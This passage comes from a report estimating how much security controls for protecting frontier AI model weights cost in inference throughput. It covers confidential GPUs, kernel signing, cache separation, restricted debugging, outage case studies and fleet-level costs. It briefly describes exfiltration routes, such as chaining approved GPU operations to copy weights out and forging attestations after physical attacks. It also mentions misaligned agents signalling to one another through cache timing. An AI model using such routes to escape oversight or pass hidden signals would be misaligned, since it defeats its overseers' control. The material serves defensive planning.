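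Signing code itself need not take long. *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how Amazon Web Services releases the software beneath its virtual machines. At least one other team member or stakeholder and one experienced reviewer examine each change. Nobody can bypass the automated checks, and only the release pipeline can use the signing key. New versions go out in waves, and the system reverses them automatically if something looks wrong.

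Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, also releases software in waves. One of its systems started more than 50 deployments in one week. Neither example shows how long a review would take if reviewers had to look for code planted by a state.

### Why verified fused kernels add work

Signing individual operations doesn't stop an intruder from combining approved ones to steal weights. Suppose the server needs one approved operation that copies a block of GPU memory and another that sends results to the CPU. An intruder who controls the host, and so chooses the order and inputs, could copy weights into the area for results and send them out as if they were answers.

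Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The GPU's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, which requires the chip maker's cooperation. Alternatively, the lab could allow only fused kernels that it has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. A fused kernel performs many operations as one program, so the host cannot insert a step into the middle or redirect intermediate results.

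Fused kernels might make a protected server faster because they reduce the number of submissions, each of which takes at least 12 microseconds longer under confidential computing. Firmware that checks the order of operations could add time to every submission, but the draft gives no estimate of how much.

Fusing kernels adds engineering work, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as added implementation complexity. Engineers can normally build a new model largely from existing kernels, but a large fused kernel fits one model design, one number format and one type of GPU. A lab with four designs, two formats and three GPU types could have 24 combinations to maintain. If a researcher changes how attention works, the team has to rewrite and verify the whole kernel that contains it, even if everything else stays the same.

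Verifying even stable software can take a lot of work. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Amazon's machine-checked proof that its new isolation software keeps virtual machines apart runs to 330,000 lines. A company can spread that effort over years of use, but a lab that replaces its kernels every few weeks would need proofs it can update just as quickly, or a weaker form of checking.

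### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a container or virtual machine that limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach. Some sandboxes intercept every request the program makes to the operating system, which slows file and network access much more than arithmetic.

Inference is mostly arithmetic, but a sandbox may slow the CPU's commands to a protected GPU. When Asad and Grunseid traced a protected server, these commands appeared as requests to the operating system. If a sandbox added 2 microseconds to each of the 185 command submissions in their Qwen example, the 6.79 ms step would take about 0.4 ms longer, and throughput would fall by roughly 5%. A sandbox built as a virtual machine would avoid most of this delay, because the program inside sends its requests to its own operating system.

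For a lab whose users are its own agents, the sandboxes around the code the agents write matter more. Thiergart and colleagues place the experiments that run this code outside the weight enclaves. A slow sandbox there delays the agent, but the GPU can serve other requests while the agent waits. The fleet loses throughput only if the waiting agents' KV caches fill memory that other requests need.

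### Separate caches for separate users

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. A server can process that text once and reuse the resulting KV cache entries for all users. But the server responds faster when the opening text is already cached, so a user who measures response times can work out whether someone else has sent the same text. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, but the server then has to process and store the shared text separately for each user.

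The table shows an invented example with 100 users who send ten requests each. Every prompt has 10,000 tokens of shared text and 2,000 of its own, and each token takes up 100 KB of cache.

| Who shares the cache | Times the server processes the shared text | Prompt tokens processed | Memory for the shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1 | 2.01 million | 1 GB |
| Only requests from the same user | 100 | 3.00 million | Up to 100 GB |
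| Nobody | 1,000 | 12.00 million | 1 GB per open request |

If prefill took a fifth of the server's time with full sharing, separate caches for each user would add about 10% to the server's total work and reduce throughput by 9%. Without any sharing, throughput would fall by half. The extra memory use could reduce throughput further by leaving room for fewer requests at once.

Users can notice lost cache hits. A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, removed part of the conversation before every request, so the server could no longer reuse its cache. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) gives this as the likely reason some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

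A lab that serves only its own agents has less reason to separate their caches. Separation does not protect the weights, and thousands of agents may share the same instructions and code, which would have to be processed again for each agent. Separate caches might still help keep projects secret from one another. Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned models as a possible insider threat, and agents could use cache timing to pass signals. One cache per project would address both concerns with much less repeated computation than one per agent, if most of the shared text belongs to a single project.

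### Hiding the length of responses

Encryption hides the text of a response but not the size or timing of the packets that carry it. If a server sends each token as soon as it is ready, an observer can count the packets and compare their sizes. The server can hide the sizes by padding every packet to the same length, and make the count less revealing by sending tokens in groups.

The model doesn't have to generate anything extra when the server pads tokens or sends them in groups. If the server pads each four-byte token to 256 bytes, a fleet that produces a million tokens per second sends 256 MB/s instead of 4 MB/s. If the server sends 20 tokens at a time and each takes 20 ms to generate, the first token in a group waits 0.38 seconds for the last. A person watching the text appear would notice the wait, but it would barely delay an agent that needs the complete answer before it can act.

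Inside a lab, padding matters mainly on links that an outsider could tap, such as those between buildings. Padding added inside a weight enclave counts towards the physical cap on data leaving the enclave, so the lab would have to send fewer real tokens or raise the cap, which would let a thief take out more data. Adding the padding just outside the enclave avoids this problem.

### What operators can no longer see

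When a server misbehaves, an engineer normally opens a remote shell and types commands to find the cause. If that fails, they can pause the program in a debugger, save a copy of its memory or turn on detailed logs. The memory copy would contain the weights, and the logs may contain prompts and answers, so a hardened fleet has to withhold or heavily restrict these tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest leaving out the control programs that cloud providers often install in their customers' virtual machines.

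Confidential computing disables some tools even for engineers who are allowed to log in. Asad and Grunseid could start NVIDIA's profiler on a protected server, but it turned off GPU tracing, so they found the slow submissions by tracing activity on the CPU. To time individual submissions, they had to put the GPU in a debug mode that slowed it down, so they left those runs out of their throughput results.

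Asad and Grunseid also switched the kernel-selection software to the GPU's own clock because the standard GPU timers are unreliable in confidential mode. They do not report how much throughput this recovered.

One of Asad and Grunseid's early tests measured a 16% penalty for a workload whose real penalty was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a faulty state. It appeared 100% busy while producing less, and a reboot fixed it. Asad and Grunseid treat this as a benchmarking problem rather than a slowdown caused by protection, and they advise operators to rely on CPU profiling, CPU-side timing markers and total throughput. In a fleet, an operator who saw only the utilisation figure might mistake such a server for a healthy one under heavy load.

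### Amazon's Nitro System and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Large services already run without general operator access. AWS states that no person or system can log in to the host machines of its Nitro System or read the memory of the virtual machines on them. Maintenance staff use a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro components never start a connection, so other systems have to request information through defined interfaces.

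AWS acknowledges that, in rare cases, these restrictions prevent its engineers from investigating a fault where it occurs. The engineers then have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate hardware that allows debugging. AWS calls this less convenient and says it has to test more thoroughly before each release as a result.

The same approach works for AI inference. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, every model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, runs on an engine that gives operators no access.

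Nitro by itself keeps out only Amazon's staff. A customer's engineers can still log in to their own virtual machines unless the customer blocks them. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends considering such a block for highly sensitive data. A lab that wants to protect weights from its own staff, or from someone who has stolen their passwords, has to block these logins as well as Amazon's access. It then loses the debugging access that Amazon's customers normally keep.

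Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for iPhones and other Apple devices, both locks down its software and restricts operator access. Apple can do this because it owns the servers and writes the software. According to Apple's 2024 description, the system doesn't allow remote shells or interactive debugging, even during an outage. Only predefined and audited logs and metrics may leave a server, so engineers have to decide before a release what they will need to know when something fails.

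### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs worsened some of Claude's answers. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of the episode, describes them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and two days later the error affected 16% of requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.
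- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips caused occasional nonsense, such as Thai characters in English answers. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a compiler bug that could make the model discard its most likely next token. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

Anthropic's engineers could not freely read the conversations that users complained about. The company explained that its privacy protection "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

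The postmortem gives other reasons for the delay. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic had no ready way to connect complaints with recent changes. It is therefore impossible to say how many of the 30 days were due to the privacy controls. More access might not have helped much with the compiler bug, whose behaviour depended on whether debugging tools were on.

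The case also differs from a weight enclave because Anthropic's controls protected customers' conversations. A lab that serves only its own agents could let approved engineers read the agents' conversations without exposing any weights. The lab would still want to limit the number of readers, since the conversations may contain research secrets. At least the routing error would probably be easier to find on such a fleet.

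### Later incidents

Diagnosis can be slow even when nobody blames access controls, as it was for the Claude Code bug that caused the lost cache hits. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear a model's old reasoning once, after a conversation had been idle for an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the fault, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

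Cloudflare's outages are clearer evidence that security can delay a repair. Its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and failed again on 5 December for 28% of the applications behind it, this time for 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that in both cases the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Some of those tools also depended on the network that had failed.

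Meta had a similar experience in October 2021. *More details about the October 4 outage* (Hasnain, 2021) reproduces a passage in which Meta's engineers say that measures against unauthorised access slowed their recovery from their own mistake. They considered better daily security worth "a slower recovery from a hopefully rare event like this".

### Two-person approval

Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations, especially those involving the weights or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of five clearance levels. The lab can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between people or by using software that requires both approvals. The US standards that their draft builds on recommend rotating these duties so that the same two people cannot easily conspire, and this rotation requires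 the lab to clear more people.

The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the hardened rooms that house the servers. Keeping two people there for all 168 hours of the week takes at least nine staff working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A repair technician without the highest clearance also needs an escort who has it.

Waiting for a second approval reduces throughput only slightly when it affects one server at a time. Suppose a fleet runs 1,000 copies of a model, ten fail each day in a way that needs a second approval to fix, and each waits half an hour. The fleet loses five hours of work out of 24,000, or 0.02%. If the whole fleet had to wait half an hour once a week, it would lose 0.3%. A lab could avoid many of these waits by having two people approve certain emergency steps in advance, such as returning to the previous signed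 version.

### What the delays cost in output

AWS, Anthropic and Cloudflare describe how restrictions slowed their staff, but none reports how many hours the restrictions added, and none of the Hopper and Blackwell benchmarks measures this delay. The effect on a whole fleet is therefore unmeasured. The table converts some assumed delays into a share of a year's output.

| Assumed delay | Output lost |
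|---|---|
| The whole fleet is down for an extra 130 minutes, the length of Cloudflare's November outage | 0.02% |
| A bug that makes 16% of answers useless lasts two weeks longer | 0.6% |
| A fix that would recover 35% of throughput arrives two weeks late | 1.3% |
| Every release arrives a month late, while new software raises throughput by 3% a month | 3% |

On these assumptions, slow releases reduce throughput far more than slow repairs. Delaying every release by a month loses almost as much throughput as confidential computing does on patched software (about 5%), while a single long outage has little effect. A lab that wants to limit the loss should therefore speed up review and signing first. The table leaves out engineers' time, which may be the larger loss in a lab with many GPUs and few people cleared to work on them.

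### How far automation can replace access

Supporters of restricted access can reply that good operators rarely need to log in, because automated systems handle routine faults faster than people do. Cloudflare's response to its outages supports part of this. It now releases most configuration changes in stages, watches the results and reverses bad changes automatically. Cloudflare says the change that caused the November outage would now affect only a small share of traffic before the system caught it.

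AI can also take over some of the review. When Anthropic later used its models to review the code that had made Claude forgetful, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Earlier, after the 2025 bugs, the company decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which would catch some faults without anyone reading users' conversations.

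In addition to automation, Cloudflare created backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services in an emergency, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. A lab cannot copy that remedy directly for a weight enclave, because a thief could also use an emergency login that reaches the weights. The lab could instead give its staff emergency commands that restart, isolate or roll back a server without showing what is in its memory.

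Test environments have a similar limit. A test copy of the system with the real weights needs the same protection and is just as hard to inspect. Engineers can use any debugger on a copy with a dummy model, but a fault that depends on the real weights may not appear there. Setting aside 1% of a fleet's GPUs for testing also reduces its capacity by about 1%, though many labs would need some test servers anyway.

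## How much protection do the measured setups give, and what would stronger hardware cost?

The measured setups, which have a performance penalty of about 5% on patched software, protect against an attacker who controls the host's software or taps the connection between CPU and GPU. They give much less protection against someone who can open the server, so they fall short of RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5.

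### What the GPU's protection depends on

The weights are probably unencrypted in GPU memory while a model runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an IBM Research and Ohio State University study of the H100, explains that the GPU needs its code and data in readable form. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs leave the weights unencrypted.

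It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Yin and Wang agree that access controls protect the B300's memory, but their source is the H100 study. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 encrypts its memory, though they could not test one because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode. NVIDIA's white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but otherwise describes encryption only for data that enters or leaves the GPU. If Blackwell does encrypt its memory, the measured penalties already include that overhead.

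Gu and colleagues tested part of the H100's access controls by using the host to read all 16 MB of the GPU's register space, which holds its settings and status. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA does not document most of these fields, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them matter.

The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU, which isolates the confidential virtual machine that can configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into that virtual machine therefore also defeats the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies that found flaws in AMD's or Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines.

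Some information about the GPU's activity leaks as well. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves their headers readable. A hostile host might repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing those headers. The duration of some transfers also reveals their size. None of these leaks exposes the weights, but Gu and colleagues could not fully check the path that carries weights and kernels because the NVIDIA software that handles it is closed-source.

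They recommend encrypting the headers and making transfers take the same time regardless of size. Equal timing should barely reduce throughput, since they counted only 4,394 such transfers over a virtual machine's whole life. An extra millisecond for each would add 4.4 seconds in total.

### The software that programs the NVLink switches

Fabric Manager, the host program that sets up a Blackwell server's NVLink switches, is not attested. According to Yin and Wang, customers can see whether the links look healthy but cannot verify the program's configuration or the routing tables that direct traffic.

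A hostile host could use this gap to disrupt the service but should not be able to read the traffic, because each GPU encrypts what it sends. The gap therefore probably threatens availability more than the secrecy of the weights. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can verify, and signing the routing tables. Neither change should slow inference, because Fabric Manager sets up a group of GPUs before the customer's virtual machine starts. This setup takes 10 to 20 seconds.

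### Physical attacks on current CPUs

Several research teams showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the memory protection of current CPUs. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report attacks on recent Intel and AMD server CPUs using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to forge attestations for software that ran without protection. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. The systems they broke include dstack, the Phala software that Yin and Wang used to run their confidential virtual machines.

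Intel had already placed such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection, and its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with an update. SecurityWeek reports that updates also cannot fix Battering RAM, another of the 2025 attacks. Its discoverers believe a defence would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption, according to The Hacker News (2025).

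Nertney and Mandakolathur set out NVIDIA's position two months before TEE.fail. They exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks but promise protection against "basic" ones, including devices that tap the CPU's DDR memory. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and both companies exclude such attacks from the threats they protect against.

### What the SL5 draft asks of the chips

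Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the links or attacks the chip itself. They consider one research prototype, *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), promising. It changes the firmware of a Huawei AI chip so that the chip no longer has to trust the CPU. The table compares the draft's main requirements with Blackwell and Ascend-CC.

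| SL5 draft requirement | Blackwell | Ascend-CC prototype |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator itself controls who can read its memory | No, depends on the CPU's TEE | Yes |
| The accelerator runs only signed code | Partly, checks depend on the CPU's TEE | Yes |
| Approved operations cannot be combined to leak weights | No mechanism | Checks the sequence of operations |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes | Not tested, one chip only |
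| Tamper protection for compute cores and memory | Threat model excludes sophisticated attacks | Not part of the design |

The draft does not require encrypted accelerator memory. Thiergart and colleagues accept that data must be readable during computation, and they ask for tamper protection wherever data is readable. For example, the chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.

Tamper sensors need not slow a chip down, because data does not have to pass through them. False alarms would reduce the fleet's throughput by about 0.14% if each server lost an hour a month to them.

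Such chips are harder to buy. Thiergart and colleagues write that hardware security features take years to develop, so labs have to approach chip makers while a design can still be changed.

### Why full memory protection costs more than encryption

A lab might still want encrypted GPU memory in case tamper protection fails. *CloakLM* calls the overhead prohibitive, but that may be too pessimistic for encryption alone. Blackwell already encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware at or near full speed. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured about 3,150 GB/s for GPU memory and 510 GB/s between two GPUs, so memory encryption would need about six times the capacity of NVLink encryption. The extra hardware would take up chip area and use power, but it would not necessarily slow the GPU.

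Encryption alone leaves two gaps. An attacker could alter the encrypted data, or could put back an older copy of it, which is known as a replay. Closing these gaps takes extra data, which the chip has to store and read:

- **Integrity.** The chip stores a short check code with each block of data. If someone changes the block, the code no longer matches.
- **Replay protection.** An old block still matches its old check code, so the chip also needs a version number that changes each time it writes the block. It has to protect the version numbers from replay too, usually with a tree of further check codes whose top stays on the chip. One read from memory can then require several more.

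*MGX* (2020), a proposal for protecting accelerator memory, reports that SGX, an older Intel TEE, keeps a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block. These version numbers add 11% to both storage and memory traffic, and the check codes add more.

Server CPUs avoid this overhead by leaving the protection out. According to Chuang and colleagues, manufacturers dropped integrity and replay protection when they moved TEEs from PCs to servers and raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Asad and Grunseid write that their protected server's hardware does detect altered and replayed memory, but Chuang and colleagues' account is more credible because they examined the memory encryption directly. The slowdowns measured on Hopper and Blackwell therefore probably do not include the overhead of full protection, even for the CPU's memory.

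Extra memory traffic would slow decoding most. The table shows the estimated loss for a decoding step that consists entirely of memory reads. The check-code sizes are assumed, and the results were neither measured nor simulated.

| Extra data read from GPU memory | Extra traffic | Throughput penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7-byte version number per 64 bytes, as in SGX | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| The same, plus an 8-byte check code per 64 bytes | 23.4% | 19.0% |
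| 8-byte check code per 512 bytes, version numbers not stored in memory | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The extra data also takes up memory. Suppose a B200 with 183 GB of memory holds 125 GB of weights, which leaves 58 GB for the KV cache. Version numbers as large as SGX's would reduce that to about 40 GB, so the GPU could serve 31% fewer requests at once. Throughput would fall by less than 31%, because smaller batches take less time per step.

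The lowest-overhead design in the table looks plausible for inference. The weights don't change during serving, so one version number could cover all of them. The server adds to the KV cache in a regular order, so the chip might compute those version numbers instead of storing them. The GPU also reads weights in long stretches, which suits large blocks. *MGX* proposes a scheme for accelerators that is intended to have near-zero overhead, but it predates GPUs with a confidential mode, and none of the Hopper and Blackwell benchmarks tested anything similar.

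### What Ascend-CC measured

Ascend-CC is better evidence on the cost of taking the CPU out of the trusted area, because Dhar and colleagues ran it on a real chip, the Ascend 910A. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this kind of design as one with a single TEE: the CPU only passes on encrypted data that it cannot read. A request works as follows:

1. The host copies the encrypted weights, programs and input into the accelerator's memory, along with a list of operations to run.
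2. When the host gives the command to start, the accelerator blocks the host's access to that memory.
3. The accelerator checks that the programs are genuine and in the order the model's owner approved. If they are not, it stops.
4. It decrypts the weights and the input, then runs the model. For later requests, the weights are already decrypted.
5. It encrypts the result, and only then lets the host read it.

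For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, this generally made inference less than 0.1% slower. For GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million weights, inference took 16% longer with 50 input tokens and 0.9% longer with about 2,000, equivalent to 14% and 0.9% lower throughput. GPT-Neo also took 50 to 71% longer to load, but Dhar and colleagues saw no measurable difference in loading time for the Llama models.

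The Llama figures are a poor guide to the slowdown in a modern fleet, because inference with the large models took seconds on this chip, and even a one-millisecond delay would be less than 0.1% of the total time. In Asad and Grunseid's Qwen example, a B200 completed a decoding step in 4.51 ms, so an extra millisecond per step would cut throughput by 18%. The true delay may be much smaller. Dhar and colleagues put the time to encrypt or decrypt a request's data at around 0.1 ms, and adding that to each step would cut the B200 server's throughput by about 2%.

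They also served only one request at a time. They expect slightly more overhead with larger batches but report no results. A busy server adds and removes requests constantly, so the approved sequence of operations would have to allow for batches of different sizes. The software that picks the next token and detects the end of an answer normally runs partly on the CPU, so it has to move to the accelerator if the CPU isn't allowed to read the tokens. A lab that mainly wants to protect its weights could let the CPU handle the text and block its access only to the weights, though the SL5 draft also calls for encrypted outputs.

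Even so, the prototype suggests that stronger isolation doesn't have to be slower than NVIDIA's current method. The accelerator checks a whole list of operations at once, while a protected NVIDIA GPU receives each kernel submission through an encrypted channel. CUDA graphs save time in a similar way, by submitting many kernels together.

Ascend-CC protects a model from physical attacks only if nobody can read the accelerator's memory directly. Dhar and colleagues argue that a cloud provider with physical access cannot steal the model, because everything entering or leaving the chip is encrypted, but the weights sit decrypted in the accelerator's memory. They also leave out side channels, such as information leaked through timing or power use.

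### Can a guarded building make up for weaker chips?

If the chips themselves have to withstand physical attack, the performance penalty for securing inference against state attackers may be higher than today's figures suggest. Adding the lowest and highest memory-protection overheads in the table to a 5% penalty would give a total of about 6 to 23%. If the building can keep attackers away from the chips, the penalty could stay near 5%.

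The 2025 attacks all require physical access, which gives some support to relying on the building's security. After Battering RAM, Intel advised guarding the machines. GPU memory is harder to reach than the CPU's because it sits inside the same package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues write that probing it is technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Physical security therefore matters most for the CPU's memory, which sits in separate modules on the motherboard and whose protections researchers have already broken.

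Thiergart and colleagues would require the rooms that house the protected network to have double-door entrances, motion sensors, shielding against radio signals, and no gaps in their walls, floors or ceilings. They would also require shielded racks for systems that process the protected models, and hardened, alarmed conduit for cables that carry a weight enclave's traffic out of these rooms, even if the traffic is encrypted. These measures take money and construction time, but they would slow the GPUs only if the shielding limited their power or cooling.

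Even if the data center is physically secure, an attacker could buy a CPU, extract its signing key at home and use it to forge an attestation. If the lab's key service accepts any genuine Intel CPU, it might release the weight key to the attacker's machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved CPUs that are known to be in secure places. The service would check the list only when a server starts, so the time per token would not change. The SL5 draft's isolated network would also help, because an outside machine could not contact the key service.

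Insiders and suppliers are harder to defend against. A technician with a few minutes alone at a server is already inside the walls, which is one reason the draft requires two authorised people in the room. Guards would not notice if an attacker had altered a chip at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask for X-ray and electrical inspections of critical hardware, and for tamper protection from design through manufacturing. They treat guarded rooms and tamper-resistant accelerators as complements, so a lab with only the rooms would not meet the draft's requirements.

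For a lab that owns its building, the evidence supports the lower estimate of the effect on throughput. The draft calls for tamper protection instead of memory encryption, and most of its other physical measures don't change what the GPUs do. The effect of the new isolation and sequence checking is the least certain, because nobody has measured it on a large, busy fleet. A developer who rents servers has to rely on the cloud provider's building and staff, so they have a stronger reason to want memory protection in the chip itself, even if it reduces throughput by another 10 or 20%.

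## What do the penalties add up to when many copies do AI research?

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 copies of a model as researchers, and protection reduces their throughput by 5.4%. To get the same output, the lab would need extra computing power equal to about 7,600 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which would cost roughly $130 million a year. Without that extra power, it would reach any given level of output about two weeks later. A 30% penalty would cost about $1 billion a year or delay the work by three months. Research agents may lose more than 5.4% even on patched software, because they make many short requests, but none of the Hopper and Blackwell benchmarks covers this kind of work.

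### From percentages to machines

A server that loses a share p of its throughput needs 1 ÷ (1 − p) times the capacity to produce the same output. The factor is 1.015 for a penalty of 1.5%, 1.057 for 5.4% and 1.43 for 30%.

According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, OpenAI envisions hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns". In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to run 300,000 copies in early 2027 on computing power equivalent to 400,000 H100s. At that ratio, 100,000 copies would need the equivalent of about 133,000 H100s.

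The ratio is uncertain. Dean assumes inference chips designed in-house, with twice the memory bandwidth of an H100 for the same computing power, so ordinary GPUs might support fewer copies. He also assumes an average context of 20,000 tokens, which is short for an agent.

A lab's compute budget and fleet size give a rough hourly price for computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. For an average fleet of about one million H100-equivalents, that is roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour.

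Anthropic's deal with xAI gives an upper limit on the hourly price of an H100-equivalent. clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarises articles, puts the deal at up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. Charging the whole sum to the first data centre gives $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with the $2 used in the table.

| Throughput penalty | Example of where it occurred | Extra H100-equivalents for 100,000 copies | Extra cost per year |
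|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Four B200s, patched, long answers | 2,000 | $36 million |
| 5.4% | Eight B200s, patched, 64 or more requests | 7,600 | $133 million |
| 14.4% | Eight B200s, patched, short answers | 22,400 | $393 million |
| 30% | Verma and Drean's test of Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, stock vLLM, 32 requests | 57,100 | $1.0 billion |

At $5.70 an hour, the 5.4% penalty would cost about $380 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $380 million is about 1% of that, and the lower estimate is a third of a percent.

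The penalty applies only to machines that run the protected model. Dean expects research copies to use 6% of the company's computing power, so making up for a 5.4% loss would take about 0.3% of the total, and making up for a 30% loss would take 2.6%. He expects generating training data to use another 20%. If the protected model did that work too, making up for the same losses would take 1.5% and 11% of the total.

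However, a lab may not be able to buy the machines quickly. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely soon, particularly for the long contexts that agents use. A lab that cannot get more machines has to accept less output.

### Fewer copies or slower copies

A lab can absorb that loss either by keeping all its copies and letting each work more slowly, or by running fewer copies so that each gets more of the hardware.

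Losing 5% of the copies probably slows research by less than 5%, because copies duplicate one another's work and compete for the same experiments. Forethought, a research organisation that models AI progress, treats research labour and computing power for experiments as separate inputs. Dean caps the research copies at 6% of computing power because a larger share would leave too little for experiments.

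A simple model of this makes research speed proportional to the number of copies raised to a power below one, multiplied by the speed of each copy. The right power is uncertain, so the table uses 0.4 and 0.7 as illustrations, starting from 100,000 copies.

| Case | Copies | Speed of each copy | Research speed lost, power 0.4 | Research speed lost, power 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer copies | 95,000 | 100% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
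| 5% slower copies | 100,000 | 95% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% slower, copies added to restore total output | 105,300 | 95% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 30% fewer copies | 70,000 | 100% | 13% | 22% |
| 30% slower copies | 100,000 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% slower, copies added to restore total output | 142,900 | 70% | 19% | 10% |

Extra copies can restore the total number of tokens, but they don't make any single chain of reasoning finish sooner. If a proof or a debugging session needs 100,000 tokens, each depending on the last, it takes 43% longer when the token rate falls by 30%.

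The table overstates the harm from slower copies, because agents also spend time waiting for tools such as compilers and tests. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Generating tokens took 41% of the time needed to answer a request, and tools took nearly all the rest. At those proportions, generating tokens 30% more slowly would cut an agent's speed by only 15%, which would do about as much harm as losing 30% of the copies. Slower tokens would do more harm to an agent that rarely uses tools.

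### Fast models lose more from the same delay

On stock software, protection adds a delay to every decoding step, so a percentage slowdown measured at one speed does not apply at another. The table applies three measured delays to two speeds. The slower speed, 61 tokens per second, is the median that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues estimated for Codex while it was writing. The faster speed, 230 tokens per second, is Dean's forecast for early 2027.

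| Delay added to each step | Source of the delay | From 61 tokens/s | From 230 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 ms | One GPU, overlap off with and without protection | 60 (−2%) | 213 (−7%) |
| 2.28 ms | Stock vLLM, 8 requests | 54 (−12%) | 151 (−34%) |
| 8.7 ms | Stock vLLM, 128 requests | 40 (−35%) | 77 (−67%) |

The evidence is strongest for the smallest delay. Asad and Grunseid measured 0.33 to 0.36 ms with Nemotron on a B200, and Yin and Wang measured 0.36 ms with a different model and serving program on a B300. The calculation assumes one token per step, so it does not cover speculative decoding.

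A lab can recover some speed by putting fewer copies on each machine. Dean calculates that 1,000 of his assumed chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy in the second arrangement is 30 times as fast, but total output is 93% lower. His figures also imply that removing about 7% of the copies from the first arrangement would shorten each step by 5% and reduce total output by only 2 to 3%. Removing copies helps when reading their caches takes up much of each step, but it cannot remove a fixed delay.

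### What agents ask of a server

An agent works in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes a short command, waits for a tool to run it, and reads the result. On each turn, the agent sends the server nearly the same text as the last time, so the server can reuse most of its KV cache.

Several traces (records of real requests) show this pattern. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest fleet, with 11.7 million requests on a general-purpose agent platform with over 10,000 GPUs. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers Microsoft's office products, including a Deep Research agent that answers questions through long series of searches. *TokTier* (2026) includes a public trace of coding agents that worked without a human.

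| Trace | Typical context | Typical output per request | Input served from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, coding | 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new | 214 tokens | 95.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, general agents | 70,000 tokens | 188 tokens | 98.1% (median request) |
| Arya and colleagues, Deep Research | 10,000 tokens, growing to 68,000 by the 30th call | Not given | About 80% |
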